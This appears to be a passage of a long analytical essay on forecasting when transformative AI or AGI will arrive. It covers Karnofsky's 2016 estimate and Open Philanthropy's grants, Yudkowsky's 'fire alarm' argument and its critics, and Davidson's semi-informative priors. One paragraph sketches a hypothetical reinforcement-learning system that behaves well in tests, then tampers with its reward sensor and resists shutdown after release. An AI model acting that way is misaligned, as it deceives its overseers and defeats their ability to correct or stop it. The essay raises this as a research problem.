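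Outsiders therefore had only Karnofsky's word and some information about how he had tested it. He and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers outside their close circle for a conversation and spoke to 25. They made a particular effort to reach sceptics but met fewer strong ones than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. However, many of the conversations were short, most of the researchers had given little thought to the risks, and a few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are some evidence that researchers didn't find his plans absurd, but they are a poor test of a particular probability.

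Karnofsky's advisers were also close to him personally. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would have learned less from strangers who had no time for long discussions. But people who talk to one another constantly tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent advisers.

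### From a probability to a priority

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, their neglectedness (how little other people were doing) and their tractability (how much additional work could help). Karnofsky used the 10% estimate to judge two of the three.

On importance, he worried mainly about misuse of powerful AI and about accidents in which an AI system pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. He expected AI to be good for the world overall, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions. He still thought the stakes were high enough to make the issue important even if it had only a 10% chance of mattering within twenty years.

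With a 10% chance of arriving, transformative AI outweighs a problem that is certain to matter only if its stakes are more than ten times as high. If its arrival would then carry only a 5% chance of catastrophe, the stakes have to be more than 200 times as high (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05)). Karnofsky gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had estimated that its most ambitious goals in American policy could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the threshold was high, but a permanent global disaster could plausibly exceed it.

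The case that the risks were neglected depended much less on when transformative AI would arrive. A few organisations worked on reducing the risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think that the important methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical work would probably be irrelevant. This argument is much weaker if AI arrives within twenty years. The 10% estimate therefore raised the value of early work in two legitimate ways, since it implied a higher chance that AI would arrive soon (p) and a higher chance that current research would still apply (r). Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had likewise judged current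 work more relevant if AI came soon.

Karnofsky had also come to believe that some technical problems were worth working on whenever AI arrived, whether in fifteen years or forty. One concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable system might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and that it will keep the reward longer if nobody can shut it down. It might behave well in every test, then tamper with the sensor and resist shutdown only after its release, once it had learned enough about the world.

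He chose twenty years because he thought philanthropy was slow. Foundations often achieve most by helping organisations and research fields grow, which can take decades to produce results, so something that might happen in twenty years is urgent for them. He based the window on how long a funder needs to prepare, and it had little to do with AI. A company that can change its plans in a month would have reason to choose a shorter window.

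Karnofsky said that if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years were negligible, AI would still be important enough to be one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but it wouldn't have had such a high priority in 2016. Senior staff time was Open Philanthropy's scarcest resource that year, and the 10% estimate affected how much of it went to AI, not whether Open Philanthropy worked on AI at all.

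### Staff time before money

Karnofsky (2016) announced the new priority in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, a week before he published the estimate. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would spend significant time on it. Open Philanthropy hoped to recommend at least $10 million of grants that year in each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. It set no such target for AI, where it wanted to prepare for later grants.

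Karnofsky expected the plan to leave less time for choosing other causes and for improving how Open Philanthropy compared grants, and it was one reason he set no goal for scientific research in 2016. But he planned to reconsider the allocation of staff time in about a year, which suits a moderately robust estimate. He expected the 10% to hold for at least six to twelve months, and if it then fell, Open Philanthropy could move its staff to other work more easily than it could have taken back a large grant.

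The decision also fitted a general policy. In April, Karnofsky (2016) had explained in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that had a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, a grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky cited risky grants that seemed to have had enormous effects, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research that raised crop yields in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

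The policy made it easier to act on a 10% chance, but it also made mistakes harder to notice. Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, and it accepted some risk of conflicts of interest and of an "echo chamber". Karnofsky thought the best opportunities would often look badly supported to outsiders, which may be true, but so do bad ones. His safeguards were to tell whoever made the decision about any relationships, to seek the best counterarguments, and to consult staff without personal ties to the people involved.

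Karnofsky's reservations about the AI work included the risk of an echo chamber, since the advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. He also feared that publicity about the risks would lead to exaggerated news stories and then to premature regulation, which might slow useful AI or drive research abroad. He recognized that other people might do all the necessary work, that catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent, and that planning for a technology so distant and poorly understood might be futile. Of these worries, only the echo chamber has much to do with the probability of early arrival. The others concern how much good the work would do, and they would have applied even if he had been certain of the date.

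### The grants through 2019

Before the estimate, Open Philanthropy's main contribution to AI safety was about $1.2 million in 2015 for the Future of Life Institute's research grants. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. It hoped that an academic centre would make AI safety a more established field and draw researchers into it. Alongside the grant, staff recorded a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

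Open Philanthropy also funded existing organisations. It gave the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford $1,995,425 in March 2017 (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). That October, five years after Karnofsky's critique, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). A larger series of awards to the Oxford institute followed, worth up to £13.4 million over three years. The title of the grant record, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), indicates that this money was not only for AI.

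The biggest grant of the period went to a think tank in Washington, which received $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). In *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that the centre would analyse policy on security and new technologies under Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. The Berkeley centre received another $200,000 in November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019).

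These five grants from August 2016 onwards total about $66.5 million, excluding the awards for catastrophic risks in general. A new academic field or a policy institute can be useful whether transformative AI arrives in fifteen years or in fifty, so most of this spending would make sense to someone who rejected Karnofsky's 10%, though perhaps not on the same scale.

The chance of early arrival played a more direct part in Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy argued that its work on AI would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, and that OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups working only on safety. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading developer would help it respond to whatever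 happened. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's previous AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, the benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's public backing of it as a safety project. This objection applies whenever AI arrives, but whether it is right matters more if AI arrives early. If OpenAI was going to have great influence within twenty years, the grant could do a great deal of good by giving it a board member who made it more careful, or a great deal of harm by giving it an undeserved reputation for safety.

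## Yudkowsky's 2017 argument against waiting for a clear sign

Someone who distrusted estimates like Karnofsky's could plan to wait until AGI was visibly close and prepare then, much as Hanson recommended. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this plan in a long essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced in its October 2017 newsletter. His argument has four premises:

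- People often fail to react to a danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them out of the building mainly by making it socially safe to leave.
- Nothing short of AGI itself will have this effect for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every earlier sign.
- Anyone who waits for an undisputed sign will therefore start too late or not at all.
- Some useful work is possible already.

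Yudkowsky concluded that people who meant to work on AGI safety eventually should begin at once. To show that useful work was already possible, he cited three sets of research proposals. He told anyone who thought them worthless to spend two hours looking for something better before declaring that nothing could be done. He also repeated Russell's story of aliens due to arrive in thirty years. He added that someone with a good reason to wait would have a schedule of what to start and when, and he thought people who postponed the work had no such schedule.

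### The smoke-filled room

The first premise draws on an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes.

| Company in the room | Result |
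|---|---|
| None | 75% of students reported the smoke |
| Two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it |
| Two other students | someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups |

According to Gizmodo, the students who reported the smoke when alone did so within about two minutes. If students in groups of three had been as likely to report it as students who were alone, at least one person would have done so in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual share was 38%, and only one of the 24 students in those groups reported it in the first four minutes.

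Yudkowsky argued that people hide their fear while they check how others are reacting, so everyone looks calm. He noted that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since he couldn't remember an alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. Yet people don't feel awkward about leaving when an alarm rings. He inferred that they hesitate over smoke mainly because they worry about what others will think, rather than because they doubt there is a fire.

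The students who stayed gave a different account, saying they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley thought that calm companions had made the smoke seem less dangerous. If the same happens with AI, a researcher's sincere private estimate may be too low because their colleagues seem unworried, and asking for it in confidence won't help. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* gives another of the two psychologists' explanations, that people in a group feel less responsible because they expect someone else to act. Making it socially safe to react would do little to make them feel more responsible.

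Later research has found the bystander effect in some situations but not others. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which it disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to help. The same article reports that someone intervened in nine out of ten violent or aggressive incidents caught on security cameras in three countries. That figure is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems, because someone in a crowd may well step in even if each person is less likely to. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence Contexts* found mixed results across studies. In *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, the presence of others made people less willing to run for help or fetch a defibrillator,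 but did not affect their willingness to use one, which was low anyway.

The effect therefore seems most reliable when people can't tell whether there is an emergency, as with smoke from a vent. AI in 2017 was a good example of this uncertainty. But the same research suggests that people may overcome their hesitation as a danger becomes plainer, even without an alarm. The 1968 experiment can't settle whether an alarm is needed, because it didn't include one.

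### Why every sign would be open to dispute

To support the second premise, Yudkowsky pointed to inventors who had misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thought people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that they may still not see how until just before someone succeeds. He didn't claim that a forecast of fifty years usually means success is two years away.

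Rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 is similar, because before every roll, including the last, the player expects to need twenty more on average. Anna's forecast, with its constant yearly chance, has the same property. Clara's engineering project would give plenty of warning, because people could see each stage finished. The second premise is therefore much more plausible if AGI depends on a few discoveries than if it comes from the many small improvements that Hanson expected.

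The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most researchers know less. While Fermi's reactor was running in a Chicago squash court, physicists outside the project probably still thought nuclear energy was decades away. If an AI researcher can't see how to build AGI, that is better evidence of the limits of their own knowledge than of the leading project's.

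Yudkowsky thought many experts also judged the future by how hard their work felt. He asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be for one graduate student to reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. But people at the frontier always find their work difficult, since nobody would pay them well for something a student could do in a week. Their work will therefore feel about as hard shortly before AGI as it does decades earlier.

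Yudkowsky suspected that most predictions of when AGI would arrive, early or late, were not based on any model of progress. At one conference, a panel of famous researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a word like "it" refers to. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should have found this question easy.

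This is a good test of a narrow forecast like Clara's, but it is less fair to someone with a wide one. A demographer may be confident that a city won't double in size within ten years and still be unable to name the smallest increase that couldn't happen in two years. Similarly, a researcher might reasonably think AGI needs several major discoveries and have no idea which minor results next year will bring. But it is much harder to know that those discoveries will take decades, and the panel gave no reasons for thinking they would.

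People learn less than they expect from even a striking success, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be easier than they looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was more significant, since its methods were more general. But he said that without watching the same events on a thousand Earths, nobody could know whether a victory at Go meant that AGI was ten years away.

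The historical examples are the weakest part of this argument. Like the remarks by Rutherford and Woolley, they don't show how often experts are wrong. To show that "fifty years" is uninformative, Yudkowsky would need evidence that experts say it about as often when success is near as when it is far away. His two examples show only that they sometimes say it when success is near. That still makes it risky to rely on experts for advance warning, particularly if a mistake would be very harmful.

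Sarah Constantin, who then worked on AI applications, objected in the comments to the suggestion that AGI might already be close without outsiders knowing. She pointed out that absence of evidence is weak evidence of absence. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she wouldn't expect if secret research were far ahead. She is right that the lack of signs is some evidence against a hidden project. If a project close to success would leave a public trace half the time, seeing none should halve the odds that such a project exists.

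Constantin didn't dispute that there would be no fire alarm, and admitted that the dates she gave when pressed were inconsistent. She was confident only that ideas already published in 2017 would not, on their own, produce AGI within five to ten years. Another commenter replied that someone who spread their probability almost evenly over the next century would also give less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving that soon. Her confidence was therefore compatible with a chance of early arrival large enough to justify modest precautions.

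### The test of the agreed policy

Yudkowsky offered a test for people who felt too uncertain to act. They should imagine that they and everyone else on Earth believe AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years, and that everyone considers some policy P the right response. If this makes them feel much more comfortable doing P, he said, their hesitation was not about whether AGI would take longer than N years.

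The test helps a person notice embarrassment, but it changes more than what others will think of them. If everyone on Earth agreed on 50%, many experts would presumably have checked the number, so it would be more robust than one person's guess. Everyone's approval of P would also be some evidence that P works. And some policies work only if others join in. An agreement to slow AI development, for example, would prevent far more harm (a higher r) if every major developer kept to it. So a person might have good reasons to feel better about P in the imagined world.

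A stricter version would keep the evidence fixed and change only whether other people know about the decision. Someone considering a donation to AI safety research could ask whether they would give the money if nobody found out. If so, embarrassment is probably stopping them, but otherwise they may doubt the probability or the research.

Yudkowsky thought postponement could also become a habit. He noticed in MIRI's early years that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised students who intended to give later to donate about $5 every three months in the meantime, changing the amount and the recipient each time so that they kept reconsidering. He suggested that people who intended to work on AGI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could and then publish it, however inadequate.

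### Waiting and the probability of arrival

In the essay, Yudkowsky gave no probability of his own to compare with Open Philanthropy's 10%, and he doubted that anyone could confidently predict such a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead. He also addressed whether to act now or wait for a sign, which the break-even formula leaves out.

Answering his question still requires a probability of arrival. In the example of the $10 million research programme that averts $1 billion of loss if AGI arrives, a funder could instead keep the money and spend it only if a reliable sign appeared in time. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, spending now is worth $90 million on average (0.1 × $1 billion − $10 million). If the sign were certain to come before AGI, waiting would be worth $99 million (0.1 × $990 million), because the funder would usually save the cost. Waiting is therefore better only if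 the sign has a more than 91% chance of coming in time.

If the chance of arrival is 2%, the funder should wait only if the chance of a timely sign is above about 51%. If the chance of arrival is below 1%, the programme isn't worth funding now, whether or not a sign will come, so someone who puts it at 0.5% can agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote about signs and still decline. Someone who puts it at 10% should act now even if they think he is probably wrong about signs.

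The calculation assumes that the programme works equally well before and after the sign. Ord and Hanson thought later work would be better informed, which favours waiting. If the programme takes twenty years, that favours starting now. Waiting would also be less attractive if the sign sometimes appeared when AGI wasn't coming.

### Etzioni's canaries

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had described a convincing alarm, with an account of how much time it would leave and which projects should begin only then. Oren Etzioni came close in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He proposed several "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air:

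- AI that formulates its own learning problems, choosing what to learn and collecting the data;
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues;
- AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He excluded games such as Go because he credited those victories to the people who designed the systems. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed would already be human-level AI. If a canary collapsed, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

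The list gives a sceptic specific abilities to watch for, and it lets others check whether the sceptic has changed their mind. Its weakness is the claim about time. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that several of these abilities would mean human-level AI was near, and argues that people should therefore start preparing earlier. It compares Etzioni's plan to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation until a local epidemic starts to spread.

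Etzioni also compared planning for very unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, but he gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. His case for waiting works only if either human-level AI has almost no chance of arriving within a couple of decades or the canaries will give enough warning. A modest chance that he is wrong about both could justify some early research.

A commenter on the reply mentioned that GPT-2 had raised the best score for language models on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in early 2019, roughly when the panellist's two-year forecast ended. The panellist therefore seems to have been right that AI would stay below 80%, so at least one expert could name something AI would not achieve in that time.

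In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose signs. They would ask experts for milestones in AI progress, map how the milestones depend on each other, and treat those that several others depend on as "canaries", or early warning signs. The list would depend less on one person's intuition, but the experts would still have to agree on what the milestones mean and how long before transformative AI they would appear.

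### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood fire alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang (Grace, 2021). A person alone jumped up to investigate, but people sitting with actors stayed in the room. In her view, people usually respond to alarms because the alarm wakes them up, because it gives them an objective reason to look around, or because a university or employer will be annoyed if they stay. None of this requires a single moment when everyone realises that it is safe to react.

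She also thought people often respond to risks gradually. In a possible fire, for example, one person asks whether the others can smell smoke, another says yes, and they grow more concerned as they look into it. She also cited worries about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Both worries began with a few people and spread as evidence accumulated. She could find no single event that had persuaded everyone in either case, but people still took precautions.

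One commenter replied that Grace had only shown that alarms are rare, which Yudkowsky would accept. The commenter thought the slow response to COVID-19 and the continuing rise in global temperatures showed how badly people do without an alarm. Both sides chose their examples, so the examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they will usually act in time. Grace also said that the gradual process didn't look obviously adequate for dealing with AI.

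Her practical advice differed from Yudkowsky's. She agreed that people probably react too little when others are watching, and she wanted them to correct for this bias. But she thought someone whose best judgement was to do nothing about AGI should keep reading the evidence, and not start work merely because no alarm was coming. This is reasonable advice for people who can notice gradual changes and are willing to act alone, but Yudkowsky thought most people lacked these qualities.

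Grace also observed that people build fire alarms. A funder could decide in advance to double its spending on AI safety if a system passes a particular test, and nobody else would have to agree that the test matters. Such a plan fits RAND's advice to adjust policies as information comes in. It also largely avoids Yudkowsky's objection, provided the funder chooses a test that a system will pass early enough to leave time for the work.

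### Public agreement from 2023 to 2026

In an early attempt to sound an alarm, a forum post in April 2022 urged the leaders of effective altruism to announce that AGI might come soon. Its author quickly withdrew it as rash, apologised, and retitled it *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The author still stood by the probabilities in the post but no longer thought an alarm would lead to a coordinated effort.

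OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* reports that some people thought the release had some features of an alarm, because it raised public awareness of AI and a large increase in attention to safety followed. By then, AI had passed or was about to pass several tests that people had once suggested as alarms, and few of those people took this to mean that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky had written in 2017 that an AI which seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. After ChatGPT came out, a reader asked whether it must therefore be one. If ChatGPT is not an AGI, people did get a sign of the kind he had ruled out, but they disagreed about what it meant.

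It did become much easier to express concern in public. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

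Others still disagreed. Axios reported the same month that President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, and according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. There is also no agreed date, since respondents to even the latest AI Impacts survey gave very different answers about tasks and about occupations.

Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would win general agreement has therefore held so far. This was fairly safe to predict, because a few prominent dissenters are enough to keep it true. He was less successful in predicting that people would remain in much the same state of mind until AGI was very close. Unless it is very close now, the change since 2017 looks more like the gradual growth of concern that Grace described.

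Disagreement about when AGI will arrive has also mattered more for some policies than for others. A foundation could fund safety research in 2017 without persuading anyone that AGI was near. A laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind, so Amodei and Altman need competitors and governments to accept that the danger justifies a slower pace, even if they can't agree on the timing.

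## Tom Davidson's 2021 calculation of the probability by 2036

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate rested mostly on his advisers' judgement, so outsiders could check little of it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI from a few explicit assumptions. He gave a figure for the end of 2036, when Karnofsky's twenty years run out, so that people could compare the two estimates. He counted only AGI that costs no more than human workers, a stricter target than transformative AI.

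Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that people usually treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether they have built AGI yet. The person hears nothing about chess computers, deep learning or what experts think. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably give in 2021 to AGI arriving by 2036. He called the answer a prior, a starting estimate that people can adjust using other evidence.

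### Laplace's rule and its repair

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If an event has failed to happen in n trials, his rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next one. The rule works as if one success and one failure had been observed before the real trials began.

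By the end of 2020, researchers had tried to build AGI for 64 years without success, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for 2021. The chance of sixteen more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson didn't trust this figure, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate a lot, but from a starting point that was far too high. The figure for the first decade also changes with the length of each trial, to 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

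His repair was to keep Laplace's way of learning from failure and choose a more sensible chance of success on the first trial, f. If f is 1/300, the person reasons as if they had already seen one success and 299 failures. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 1/f), and the chance of success within m more trials is

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. The formula also implies that, as of 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 1/f − 1 years, so each choice of f corresponds to a median arrival date.

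| Chance in the first year (f) | Median date, as seen in 1956 | Chance within 20 years, as seen in 2016 | Chance by 2036, as seen at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1957 | 25% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The last column agrees with Davidson's results. Someone whose median in 1956 was the year 2255 should still have given about a 4% chance to the sixteen years after 2020.

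The failure to build AGI so far lowers these numbers less than many people would expect. If f is 1/1,000, AGI had only a 6% chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence is unsurprising and lowers the yearly chance only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% on this kind of evidence must have thought AGI very hard from the start, because the long history of failed attempts isn't enough to justify so low a number.

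The chance by 2036 also depends on when the count starts. A sceptic could start it in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. If a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research, this cuts the chance to about 0.2%, whatever the value of f. Davidson instead weighted the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that everything before 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years. With f at 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3%.

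### Choosing the first-year chance

The result depends mostly on f, and Davidson looked for comparable cases that might narrow it down.

| Comparison | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
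| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the comparison he valued most, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. These were all successes, so a typical project presumably takes longer or fails. He tried to allow for this in his estimate of 1/300. The comparison with technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. If the method gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, it would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone has seen.

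Davidson favoured values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and chose 1/300 as his central figure. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could choose a value at least three times higher or lower. A difference that large is enough to move the probability by 2036 from one side of 5% to the other.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years may be the wrong unit to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he took this as the normal rate. Publications on AI had grown by about 11% a year, so one calendar year at that rate contains about as many trials as two and a half normal years (ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5). The 64 years of failure then count as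 159 normal years, and the next sixteen count as 40. With f still at 1/300, the formula gives 40 / (159 + 40 + 299), or about 8%.

Fast growth doubles the estimate, but it adds to the number of past failures as well as future attempts. So as long as the rate is constant and the count begins in 1956, the chance by 2036 can't exceed 20%.

He also counted how many times the computing power used to train the largest AI system had doubled. He put this at about 59 times by 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 for around $4.6 million. He expected another 11 doublings by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 21 if it cost $100 billion. To compare computing power with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. This suggested that doubling total research was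 worth about five doublings of computing power. On these assumptions, he calculated a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the $100 million training run and 13% with the $100 billion one.

His central figure for this method was higher still, at 15%, mainly because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date. If AGI was not feasible until computers could match the brain, decades of failure on weaker machines are little evidence about what will happen now. This argument is reasonable, but it uses some of the evidence about how AI works that the person in isolation was supposed to lack.

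Davidson combined the three ways of counting, giving each a starting weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He then gave less weight to any assumptions that implied AGI was likely before 2020. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

Because of the adjustment for past failure, a more optimistic starting assumption can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose someone begins with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If they set f at 1/50 for the case where it is possible, they should now put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7.9%. If they were more optimistic and set f at 1/10, they should put it at 5.9%, because 64 years of failure would have surprised them so much that they should now think AGI is probably impossible.

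### How much of the 10% a prior supplies

To be comparable with Karnofsky's estimate, the calculation has to start in 2016, after 60 years of failure, and cover the next twenty years. If it counts years, the central value of f gives a probability of 5.3%, about half of his minimum. If it counts researchers instead, the same method gives 10%, assuming AI research keeps growing at 11% a year until 2036.

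For someone who accepts Davidson's central assumptions, then, the prior accounts for somewhere between half and all of the 10%. To get from 5.3% to 10%, what Karnofsky's advisers told him about deep learning only had to double the odds of early arrival. For someone who set f at 1/1,000 and so started from 1.9%, it would have had to raise them about sixfold.

AI research was growing quickly partly because deep learning had done well. Someone who starts at the higher figure of 10% because of that growth, and then raises the estimate because of deep learning's results, is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice. Davidson noted that his model doesn't treat growth as a sign of progress, so the overlap is not complete.

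Other evidence supported a lower probability. AI systems in 2016 were nowhere near doing everything a human can, and anyone who ruled out AGI for the next five years should have lowered the year-based prior from 5.3% to 4.0%. Davidson made the same correction to his own estimate, lowering his central figure for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025. That date has now passed without AGI, but the lower figure does not reflect how much AI systems have improved since he wrote, and most people would want to consider that evidence first.

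Davidson's 8% neither confirms nor refutes Karnofsky's estimate, because it covers sixteen years instead of twenty and a harder target. If Karnofsky had meant exactly 10%, spread at a constant yearly chance, the chance for the last sixteen years would have been about 8%. The calculation is most useful as a reply to someone who thinks that an estimate near 10% needs extraordinary evidence. Such an estimate doesn't need extraordinary evidence unless they also think that AGI looked like a project of many centuries in 1956.

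### Objections to the method

The report's reviewers included Robin Hanson and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discussed at length the obvious objection that AI research is not a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was much less likely in 1957 than in 2007.

He agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but thought it made little difference. He tried models in which researchers must complete several steps, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about fifty years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's. With f at 1/300, requiring two steps instead of one raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%.

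This answer works only for someone who doesn't know how many steps remain. If researchers have worked on three unrelated problems since 1956 and solved none of them, even Laplace's optimistic rule gives only a 0.8% chance (20% × 20% × 20%) of solving all three by 2036. If one discovery would solve all three, the chance is 20% again. Karnofsky's advisers had spent months on the question of how many steps remain when they wrote their list of core open problems, so their work could change the estimate far more than any refinement of the prior.

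Another worry is that the method would give a fair chance to any long-sought goal, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson replied that the inputs would be different for alchemy. Alchemists started much earlier, few people are still trying, and there are good reasons to think it impossible with their methods. AGI has a large research field, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. The reply is convincing for alchemy, but it also shows how heavily the method's results depend on the choice of inputs.

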